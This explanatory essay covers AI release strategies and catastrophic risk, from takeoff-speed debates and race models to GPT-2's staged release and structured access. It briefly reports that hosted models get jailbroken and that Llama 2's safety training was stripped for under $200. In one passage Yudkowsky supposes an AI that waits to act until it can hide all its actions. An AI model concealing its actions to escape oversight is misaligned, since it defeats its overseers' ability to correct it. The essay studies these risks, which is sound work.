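# Gradual or sudden, concentrated or widespread: how the release of powerful AI capabilities affects catastrophic risk

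## What gradual, sudden, concentrated and widespread release mean

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of data how to produce text, images, software or decisions. The leading general-purpose models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review to which more than 30 countries and international bodies sent advisers. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Releasing a model means giving people outside the developer some form of access to it. For every new model, the company has to decide who gets access, how soon and on what terms.

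A capability is something an AI system can do, whether or not anyone outside the developer knows of it. The decision to release a model affects safety because many capabilities can be used for both good and harm. For example, a hospital can use a model that finds software flaws to repair its network, but a criminal can use the same model to break in. The frontier is the highest level of capability that any existing model has reached. The public frontier counts only released models, so it can be some way behind.

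### Speed and concentration

The release of AI capabilities can vary independently in speed and concentration. Speed describes whether a capability reaches the world in small steps or in one jump. Concentration is the degree to which a few companies or governments hold a capability or decide who may use it. Public debate often combines the two into a single choice between open and closed release.

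Much depends on who has the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. Anyone who has them, and enough computing power, can run the model without its maker. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. All four combinations of speed and concentration have real cases:

| | Concentrated | Widespread |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | OpenAI kept its image generator DALL·E 2 on its own servers and opened it to other firms' software after seven months | OpenAI put out its language model GPT-2 for download in four sizes over nine months |
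| Sudden | Anthropic gave Claude Mythos, a model with a leap in hacking ability, only to selected defenders in 2026 | The weights of Meta's language model LLaMA leaked online a week after Meta began taking researchers' requests for access |

The two OpenAI cases come from *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), an early attempt to set out the options between secrecy and full openness. The LLaMA leak appears in *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023), a study for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank.

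DALL·E 2 counts as concentrated however many people used it, because every picture came from OpenAI's servers and OpenAI could turn any user away. A capability is widespread when many actors can hold it without asking anyone's permission, though how many actually do depends on money, hardware and skill. Not everyone who can download a model can run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) gives hardware prices for running two large open-weight models locally. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed at least $200,000 worth of specialised chips, even with its numbers stored at reduced precision, and DeepSeek v3 needed about $256,000 worth. Renting computers is often easier, and small models that imitate DeepSeek's larger ones can run on a personal computer.

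Whether release looks gradual or sudden also depends on the period considered. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes a few months of 2025 in which DeepSeek published an open-weight model comparable to one of OpenAI's, OpenAI and Anthropic pulled ahead with new closed models, and a DeepSeek update nearly caught up again. Each release happened on a single day, but over the year they look more like a series of steps. Diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first holder to other actors, can therefore be gradual even when no single developer plans it that way.

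Releasing capabilities in a series of steps also makes it harder to assign blame. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow. It may be small for any one step, but Bengio and colleagues point out that these increments can add up to a large rise in total risk.

### Four dates for one capability

"Gradual" and "sudden" stay vague until someone puts dates to them. Four dates will do for any capability:

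- the internal date, when a model with the capability first exists inside a developer;
- the selected-access date, when chosen outsiders can use it;
- the public date, when anyone can use it through an interface the developer controls, such as a chat website;
- the open-weight date, when a model that anyone can download has it too.

These dates are for a capability rather than a product, so the open-weight date may come from another company's model. The dates can also coincide or fall out of order. LLaMA's weights, for example, went from selected researchers to the whole internet with no public interface in between.

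Suppose that on 1 March a new model from a fictional company, Alder, becomes able to break into a water plant's control system without human help. Three months later, Alder lets forty water companies use the model to test their own defences. Three months after that, it releases the model to the public with filters meant to block attacks. Nine months after the public release, another firm publishes the weights of an equally capable model.

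A second invented company, Birch, has a model with the same ability on the same 1 March. Birch uses it for its own work until 1 December, then opens it to everyone at once. Ten days later a thief puts the weights online. Birch has no separate selected-access date, and its two intervals are nine months, then ten days.

Alder's release is gradual, and Alder keeps control of the capability for fifteen months. Birch's release is sudden, and the capability goes from concentrated to widespread. For nine months only Birch has it, which makes it more concentrated than Alder's capability is at any point after the first three months. By 11 December, anyone with the hardware has it.

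The dates also determine the adaptation buffer, which is the time society has to prepare between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability. If wide availability means open weights, the water companies have twelve months from the June tests in Alder's world and ten days in Birch's. If a filtered public interface counts, the buffer shrinks to three months in Alder's world and disappears in Birch's. Anyone who quotes a figure for the buffer should say which end point they used.

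A related measure, the open-weight lag, is the time between the first closed model at a given level of capability and the first open-weight model at that level. Alder's lag is nine months counting from its model's public release, and fifteen counting from when its own engineers first had the model.

### What the developer can still control

Solaiman arranges the options in six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. One of the six is unlike the rest. Staged release means release in steps, to more users or with stronger versions over time, and a developer can stage almost any of the other forms. It describes speed, while the other levels describe who can get at the model and how. Brammer leaves it out of a later seven-level version, which adds the publication of technical papers and separates downloads for approved applicants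 from downloads for all. For the question of control, the options reduce to six forms:

| Form of access | Can the developer monitor use? | Can it change the safeguards? | Can it withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Selected outsiders, on the developer's servers | Yes, though users may share logins | Yes | Yes |
| Public website or app | Yes | Yes | Yes |
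| Programming interface (API), through which other firms' software sends requests to the model | Yes, and it can limit the number of requests | Yes | Yes |
| Download for approved applicants | It knows who applied, but not what they do | Only in new versions | No, copies remain |
| Open weights, with or without training data and code | No | Only in new versions | No |

Internal use before or without any release is also called internal deployment. The next three forms in the table are types of structured access, in which people use the model through an interface the developer controls, without receiving the model itself.

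The most important distinction is between models that people use through an interface and models they can download. While a model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can log requests, refuse them, or close accounts, and a fix reaches all users at once. A downloaded model runs on machines the developer doesn't control. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can find another copy, and nobody can make users install a safer version. Safeguards built into a downloaded model offer limited protection. Brammer cites researchers who removed the safety training from one version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

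A "yes" in the table means only that the developer has the means to act. The developer may not check its logs, and users may jailbreak a hosted model, which means tricking it into answering requests it should refuse. A leak can also suddenly move a model to the bottom row. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before releasing the weights, but Solaiman reports that the weights leaked after 12 days.

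Two different policies, nonproliferation and resilience, are therefore appealing. Nonproliferation tries to reduce risk by keeping a capability out of most hands, so it can do little once capable weights are in circulation. Resilience is society's ability to resist, absorb and recover from harm once many people hold the capability.

### Catastrophic and systemic risk

"Catastrophic" describes the size of a harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts that size at several million deaths, or severe disruption of the social and political order. Existential risks are the catastrophic risks that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential.

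Legislators have set a much lower threshold. Under *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the largest AI models, a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. Measured in people harmed, the two thresholds are tens of thousands of times apart, so a claim that a release poses a "catastrophic risk" is hard to assess without knowing which threshold is meant. The Californian definition excludes risks from information already publicly available in similar form, which amounts to a test of marginal risk. The law also covers unreleased models, since large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic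 risk from internal use.

"Systemic" describes how a harm spreads. A systemic risk is the risk that a failure passes through connected institutions or infrastructure and disables much of the whole. The term originated in finance, where it refers to the possible collapse of an entire financial system or market, according to *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025). PreventionWeb's *systemic risk* page gives an example that didn't involve AI. In February 2021, a winter storm hit Texas, and demand for heating overloaded the power grid while poorly protected equipment stopped working. The power failures then disrupted water, food distribution and health services. This systemic failure killed more than 264 people, which is above California's figure but far below several million. A weapon that killed millions directly would be catastrophic even if infrastructure kept working.

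The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" in another sense. It means a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the European market because of their reach or their effects on health, safety, rights or society. A risk can qualify even if one failure doesn't set off another.

### Five routes to harm

Disputes over how to release powerful AI are to a large extent disputes over which of these dangers is the most pressing.

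- Many actors may misuse a capability. The more people who can, say, design a dangerous virus, the likelier it is that one of them wants to. Brammer rates the risk of malicious use low for fully closed models and high for fully open ones, a rating that rests largely on expert judgement.
- A few may seize power. A company, a government or a small group inside either could turn a capability that nobody else has against everyone else. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) includes the concentration of military, economic or political power among the risks it finds in the academic literature.
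- Competition may cause accidents. Developers who fear losing ground to a rival have a reason to cut short their testing, and a faulty model can then do harm that nobody intended. The usual name for this is a race to the bottom.
- Institutions may be unable to absorb a shock in time. If a new model exposes thousands of software flaws in a week and hospitals need months to repair them, the damage depends heavily on speed, even if only a few attackers have the model.
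- Human control may erode slowly. People and organisations hand over one decision after another, each for a sensible reason, until they can no longer take them back. Bengio and colleagues call the result passive loss of control. It need not involve any single incident of the kind California's definition requires, and releasing models in small steps would not obviously prevent it.

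## Early arguments about one leader or many, 2008–2019

Long before powerful general-purpose models existed, a small group of researchers disagreed about whether one project would pull far ahead of the world or many would advance together by trading ideas. If one project gets far enough ahead, nobody outside it can correct its mistakes or resist its owners. No owner dominates when dozens of projects keep pace with one another, but each risks falling behind if it slows down.

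### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question in a long series of blog posts, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's employer, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky thought that an AI would eventually be able to improve its own design, and that each improvement would make it better at finding the next. "Foom" was the nickname for the intelligence explosion he expected to follow. He argued that people had invented writing and science while their brains hardly changed, whereas an AI that rewrote its own code would directly improve its ability to make further improvements.

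Hanson answered that economies are full of such loops. For example, cheaper transport allows more specialisation, which in turn improves transport. Investors have learned to distrust business plans that forecast a slow start followed by explosive growth, because very few million-dollar investments return billions.

Even a very fast loop puts one project ahead of the rest only if its gains don't spread to them. Yudkowsky thought they wouldn't spread because AI systems of different designs can't easily trade what they have learned. Two programs may each form a concept of an apple, but each stores it in a form the other can't readily use. In 2008, programmers could buy data for a new system, but hardly anyone sold knowledge that could be plugged into it. Each system would therefore have to do its own learning, and its improvements would compound within it.

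Hanson gave the example of Douglas Engelbart's team, which set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 it showed the public the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. If a head start in self-improving tools could let a small group take over the world, this team should have been a candidate, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that building such tools takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

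Hanson also listed factors that affect how much better the best competitor in a field is than the rest. The gap widens when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when past wins help a competitor win again. It narrows when information leaks, when competitors share standards and when they buy inputs from one another. Hanson said farming and industry spread with far less inequality between winners and losers than earlier transitions did, mainly because information leaked more easily by then. He expected AI developers to settle on common standards, as most industries do.

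The two men recommended very different precautions. Yudkowsky wanted the first self-improving AI to have the right values from the start, since there might be no chance to correct it. Hanson preferred property rights, insurance against the harm an AI might do, and developers holding shares in one another so that losing the race would cost them less. They also disagreed about how long a developer could have a capability before outsiders learned of it. Yudkowsky said his argument would hold even if the intelligence explosion took two years. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but not unheard of.

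Neither forecast has held up completely. Hanson thought that copies of scanned human brains would probably come before other human-level AI. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that this looks less likely now that machine learning has progressed much faster. Hanson also called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence, and today's models are built in roughly that way. But they learn from a vast amount of human writing, which fits his view that AI would have to inherit a great deal of human content. Yudkowsky, by contrast, thought a small group of programmer-teachers could be enough to begin with.

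### Would progress jump?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defended the gradualist view in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". He proposed a test that both sides could apply, in which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be far faster than any past growth of the world economy, because doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year.

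Christiano's main argument was that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that has almost as much effect, so by the time a system could overpower everyone else, weaker systems would already have transformed the economy and the military balance. Human evolution is the obvious counterexample, because chimpanzees have brains much like ours but no comparable technology. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for the ability to do science, while engineers will select AI systems for usefulness at every step.

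In an exchange published as a transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky responded to the essay passage by passage. His central objection was that a system with 95% of the technology need not have 95% of the impact, or even 10%. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, added only a little to earlier methods and still broke the trend in playing strength. Thresholds in the outside world can also turn a small technical gain into a large change in impact. For example, an AI has a reason to wait while it can hide only 95% of what it does, and to act once it can hide everything. He also doubted that weaker systems would noticeably raise economic output, because regulation would hold them back, just as designing a vaccine faster achieves little when approval takes most of the time.

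Christiano's position is about speed and leaves open who would end up in control. The most concentrated outcome is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could overpower all rivals together. A project could reach that point even during a gradual takeoff, since a three-year lead is worth more when each year brings more progress. But *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, a later forum essay, explains that faster progress can also shorten the lead. If the leader makes only a tenth of its discoveries itself and takes the rest from public research, faster public research helps the follower too. A leader that is 300 ideas ahead has a three-year lead when the field produces 100 ideas a year, but if the pace rises to 1,000 ideas a year and it is still about 300 ahead, its lead shrinks to under four months. How much of its work a leader keeps secret therefore matters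 as much as how fast the field moves.

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group AI Impacts extended until 2020, gives some idea of how often technologies have jumped. It covers 38 historical trends, including bridge spans, explosives and chess programs, and measures each jump by how many years it put a technology ahead of its earlier trend. For example, if a quantity had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

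Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 had at least one of more than a hundred. Twelve of the 38, or 32%, had a jump of more than a hundred years that also stood out clearly from the earlier trend. Ten events produced all of these clear, large jumps. The researchers deliberately chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the share for technology in general is probably lower than 32%. The two AI trends, in image recognition and chess ratings, had no jump of more than ten years.

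The ten events give some support to both sides. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how nuclear weapons went from a newly discovered physical effect to explosives thousands of times as powerful for their weight as TNT. They resemble Yudkowsky's picture because they depend on a critical mass and followed a huge investment. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, by contrast, was a jump that came from steady progress. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but their speed didn't count as a transatlantic record until their range reached about 1,600 miles.

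A large jump on one measure doesn't always bring a large gain in power. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, ran at a loss for years. The first transatlantic telegraph was so slow that a ship would have delivered messages of more than about 1,400 words sooner. Of the ten events, nuclear weapons come closest to a capability that could have given its first holder control over everyone else, but the United States didn't gain that control. The study suggests that a sudden lead is uncommon but far from impossible.

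### How openness changes the race

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how developers could affect the size of the leader's margin. The paper is mainly about publishing source code and scientific ideas promptly, rather than letting people use a finished product.

Openness probably speeds AI progress. Code and ideas are easy to copy, so publishing them spreads current techniques immediately. The longer-term effect is less certain, because a firm that can't profit from its discoveries may invest less in making them. Bostrom's best guess was that a laboratory choosing openness on its own would still speed up the field modestly. Faster progress would leave less time to learn how to control advanced AI. A general move to openness would help safety research less than other AI research, since safety researchers probably publish most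 of their work already.

He gave more weight to the effect on the race. If every team has the same algorithms, only computing power and data still separate them, so more teams end up close to the front. Suppose a method of controlling an advanced AI takes six months to build and test once the rest of the system works. A team two years ahead can take those six months and keep its lead, but a less careful rival would overtake a team that is only two months ahead. The same applies if a safe system runs much more slowly than an unsafe one. Having more teams near the front also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

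The benefit of openness is a lower chance of monopoly. OpenAI's founders gave this as a reason for starting the company, and one of them, Elon Musk, argued that spreading AI widely was the best defence against its misuse. Bostrom accepted that openness would generally make it harder for a small group to take control of the future, except when success depends on adding one final insight to a shared body of knowledge. In that case, a small team has a fair chance of finding the insight first. In a closed world, where each team must discover everything for itself, large organisations have a much greater advantage.

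Bostrom raised two objections to the hope that many AI systems would keep one another in check. First, openness could increase the number of AIs while making them more alike, and systems built from shared code may share a flaw and fail together. Second, a balance among AIs needn't protect humans, just as other human species gained little from competition among *Homo sapiens*.

Bostrom thought that losing the option to pause was a strong reason against openness about code and science if the aim was to reduce existential risk. He described his conclusions as tentative, and the paper contains arguments rather than measurements. He favoured openness about safety techniques and about a project's goals. Outside experts may also notice dangers that insiders miss, because people can fool themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities.

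One compromise would be to publish freely now and stop when the systems become dangerous. Most of what a laboratory publishes early will have spread anyway by the final stage, so early openness does little harm. But Bostrom argued that a developer who reserves the right to stop publishing hasn't made a credible promise to share the benefits, and sharing them was the main reason for being open. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, responded to an early version of Bostrom's paper by dividing technical information more finely. For example, a developer could publish the code that defines an AI's goals while withholding the code that makes it good at achieving them.

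### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already turned the worry about racing into game theory in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report that became a journal article in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the first to finish takes everything. The model has these parts:

- Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. A high *μ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
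- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions).
- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so every precaution costs speed.
- The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*. The number *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

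Suppose all teams know one another's capabilities, and the best team leads the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s* and the runner-up accepts defeat, the runner-up's expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the level of enmity. To win, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then roughly its expected payoff. It is tempted to do this whenever *s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, or equivalently *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, the highest safety level that does not tempt the runner-up. The chance of disaster is 1 − Δ/*e*, which falls to zero once the lead is at least as large as the enmity.

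| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

When the lead is small and enmity is moderate, the leader sets its safety at 0.2. If it raised its safety to 0.3, the runner-up could expect a payoff of 0.15 by losing, or almost 0.2 by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2 and winning, so it would choose to race. If the leader stays at 0.2, the runner-up gains nothing by cutting its safety. Lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the danger only slightly when the lead is small, but by two-thirds when the lead is large.

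Adding teams raises the average chance of disaster because it shrinks the gap between the best and second-best team. With *μ* = 1 and full enmity, the average is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. Skill can counteract this. Raising *μ* from 1 to 4 makes large leads common and lowers the average for two teams to about 23%.

Information can also add to the danger. If no team knows any capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*ne*), where *n* is the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. For two teams with *μ* = 1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is then 50%, compared with 67% when everything is public. Teams that know the race is close can see exactly how much risk would win it, whereas an uninformed team can't tell whether taking a risk would change the result. This complicates the case for asking developers to disclose their progress, since disclosure helps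 society prepare but may also intensify the race. Bostrom acknowledged the problem in his paper on openness.

The percentages follow from the model's assumptions and shouldn't be read as forecasts. The model has one race with one winner, and only the winner's precautions matter. It leaves out the possibility that developers release weaker systems first and repair their faults before the stakes are so high. It also has no regulators, binding agreements or safety measures that make a product better. Full enmity is hard to believe of most companies, since it means they would be indifferent between a competitor's success and catastrophe. Other assumptions may make the model too optimistic. Its teams judge their own risks correctly, and their capabilities stay fixed, whereas a real leader can lose its margin to a leak or a theft. Despite these doubts, the direction of the effect holds, in that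 a larger lead gives a developer room to be careful, though the developer may not use it.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In the race model, the danger comes from the first team to finish. Bostrom's paper on openness also describes a later danger, when many actors have the technology. He imagined a case in which engineering a destructive microorganism became cheap while protecting against it stayed prohibitively expensive. With many independent actors, someone would eventually release such a microorganism, by accident, in war or on purpose. He developed the idea in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019).

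"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and an electric current. Physicists couldn't have known in advance that this was impossible. If it had been possible, keeping it secret for ever would have been very hard, and cities might not have survived.

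The risk that a weapon will be used grows with the number of holders. If each holder independently has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year, the yearly risk is one in 100,000 with ten holders and 63% with a million. Screening out most dangerous people wouldn't be enough if a single use could be devastating.

The hypothesis is that continuing technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom called its "semi-anarchic default condition". He meant a world with limited preventive policing, limited global governance and people with widely differing motives. He defined devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. It could come from a large number of amateurs, or from a few powerful states if a technology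 gave them a strong reason to strike first.

Bostrom considered holding back dangerous technologies and changing people's motives, but doubted that either would be enough in general. That left very effective policing and global governance. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a device that records continuously, and officials intervene when software detects someone preparing a forbidden weapon. Bostrom recognised that a state able to do this could also suppress all opposition. He argued that if the world is vulnerable in this way, the remedy for too many people having a destructive technology is to greatly concentrate the power to monitor and police them. He didn't claim that the hypothesis was true or that governments should build such a system at once.

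Responding to an early version in 2018, Hanson objected that Bostrom had looked hard for overlooked benefits of stronger government, but not as hard for overlooked dangers. The objection matters because one risk is better established than the other. Governments have often abused surveillance, but nobody knows whether the urn contains a black ball that is cheap, hard to defend against and available to many people. David Manheim, in "The Fragile World Hypothesis" (2020), argued that civilisation could instead become vulnerable through its complexity, as tightly connected systems grow more efficient and less able to survive a shock. Watching individuals for forbidden weapons would do little to prevent that kind of collapse.

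## GPT-2 and the first controlled releases, 2019–2022

Before 2019, most arguments about openness concerned systems that nobody had built, but in February 2019 OpenAI had to decide what to do with a model it already had, GPT-2. The company had trained this language model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and it could write several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the company would withhold the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" and publish a much smaller version instead.

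OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The phrase comes from computer security, where someone who finds a software flaw usually warns the maker first and tells the public later. The company feared that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce convincing text, such as fake news articles and product reviews.

### Four sizes in nine months

The four versions of GPT-2 that OpenAI released differ in their number of parameters, which is another name for the weights.

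| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Readers' credibility score | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not reported | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 out of 10 | Samples of larger models' output and a basic detector |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 out of 10 | A report on the process and a legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 out of 10 | A stronger detector |

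The pauses were meant to allow time to test the model for bias, prepare for misuse and let society get used to large language models, according to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University. OpenAI also gave four outside research groups early access to the full model.

One of these groups, at Cornell University, produced the credibility scores by asking people to judge news stories written by GPT-2. OpenAI reported in August that, in one round, 72% of readers found the stories credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had first picked out some of the better samples, as a propagandist would.

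In November, OpenAI cited the small gain between the last two sizes as a reason to release the largest model. That gain of 0.19 points is weak evidence. The appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), the Cornell team's later write-up, shows that the team tested the three sizes on three different dates, with 125 people per version of the story in the first round. Comparing each model only with the one before it also makes every step look small, although the score rose by 0.84 between the May model and the November one.

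Detection fell short of OpenAI's own standard. In August, the company estimated that a detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate to be useful, while existing methods reached the low to mid 90s. Its November detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text. Suppose a website receives a million posts a day, 1% of them machine-written, and its detector classifies both kinds correctly 95% of the time. It would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones, so about five out of six flagged posts would be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag 9,990 machine-written posts and 990 human ones.

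OpenAI also looked for misuse of GPT-2. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that misuse was possible by fine-tuning the model, or training it further on chosen texts, to produce propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism or anarchism. OpenAI saw some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but found no strong evidence of actual misuse. It admitted that it couldn't know of every threat.

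It is unclear whether the delay prevented any misuse. GPT-2's writing may have been too unreliable to be worth misusing, and OpenAI itself expected misuse to become more likely as models grew more coherent. The episode also didn't show that the company would stop if it found a serious problem. Its August post said that a partner's findings or malicious use could change the plan, but it set no threshold, and OpenAI released the last model despite the extremist propaganda and the weak detector. People often bring up GPT-2 when they discuss Anthropic's restrictions on Claude Mythos in 2026, but GPT-2 was too weak to show much about how staged release would work with a dangerous model. The release did show that a developer can take measurements between stages and let outsiders help. However, Solaiman, who led OpenAI's work on the release, later wrote that substantial research on social effects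 takes weeks, months and sometimes years.

### Critics and replicators

Some AI researchers considered the February decision a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). The decision brought OpenAI a lot of attention, but that doesn't establish its motive. EFF, a digital-rights group, argued that hinting at dangers without backing them up carried its own risks, whether or not OpenAI was right to withhold the model.

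The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company. Critics had pointed out that society survived Photoshop, but the essay argued that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip-maker NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, over five times as many as OpenAI's largest. Several teams followed OpenAI's example and limited their releases. The software company Hugging Face held back a large model, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a version of its model that was about as big as those already public.

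Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published the result to show that a malicious actor could do the same and that holding the model back was therefore futile. By November, other developers had released models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, saying that it wanted to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

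People who published similar models often justified doing so with arguments from computer security. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, arguing that defenders need to study an attack before they can stop it. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first said that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team published one, he said that they were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, pointed out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing, while OpenAI was waiting several months.

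Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether these arguments carry over to AI. They considered only deliberate misuse and protection against it, and left out the wider benefits of open science. In their framework, the balance depends on these questions:

- Would the attackers have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or from one another?
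- Can they understand it and put it to use, or does an attack also need money and skills they lack?
- Would the defenders have known about the problem without the publication?
- How many more people will now work on a defence?
- Does an effective defence exist?
- How hard is it to get that defence to everyone who needs it?

The attackers who gain most from a publication are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Which attackers fall in this zone depends on what researchers publish. A new idea mostly helps skilled teams that had nearly found it themselves, code helps less skilled teams, and trained weights help people who can't afford the training.

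A common defence of publishing is that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe wanted researchers to set this aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a reasonable way to choose a norm, but a single laboratory can't use it to judge how much its own restraint will achieve if others won't join in.

For software flaws, the answers to most of the questions favor disclosure. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to millions of machines. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own. Physical locks are very different. In 2003, a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to work out a building's master key from any one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system, building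 by building, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Nuclear engineering differs from software even more, because the blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI was often closer to the locks, because many misuses of AI exploit the way people deal with one another, which nobody can patch. In one case, criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive's voice by phone. This exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. Software might detect the fake, but only if someone monitored ordinary calls, paid for the computing and put up with false alarms. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. When the Grover team used its detector to filter the model's articles, those that passed were harder to catch until the detector had trained on many of them.

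Defenders may also not need the publication, because companies such as Facebook employ many AI researchers and are more likely than most attackers to find the same insight themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They reasoned from examples and did not measure how common such cases are. Their argument is also weaker for an AI that finds software flaws, because the defence is then a patch, as in computer security.

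### Lending the tool and keeping the design

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-3, differently. The model, which OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. The company kept the weights private and let approved users send requests to the model over the internet. It did this both for commercial reasons and because it worried that people would use an openly available GPT-3 to mass-produce disinformation.

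*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave a theory of this kind of release. A file of weights is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. Until then, researchers had mostly asked which information to publish and which to withhold. Shevlane thought that choosing what to publish could never separate good uses from bad ones, because a user either knows too little to run the system at all or knows enough to do anything with it. Microsoft researchers had run into this problem with a chatbot called DialoGPT. They worried about offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was then useless except to people who found substitute code online, for whom it worked fully.

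Shevlane saw the same fault in GPT-2's staged release. The smaller models were worse at writing fake news, but they were also worse at everything else. OpenAI also could not take them back or stop people from altering them.

Under structured access, developers instead let people use a model but withhold its design. Shevlane compared this to laboratories that make DNA to order and screen each request. Structured access requires use controls, which determine who may use a model and for what. It also requires modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from getting around the use controls by altering the model or building their own copy.

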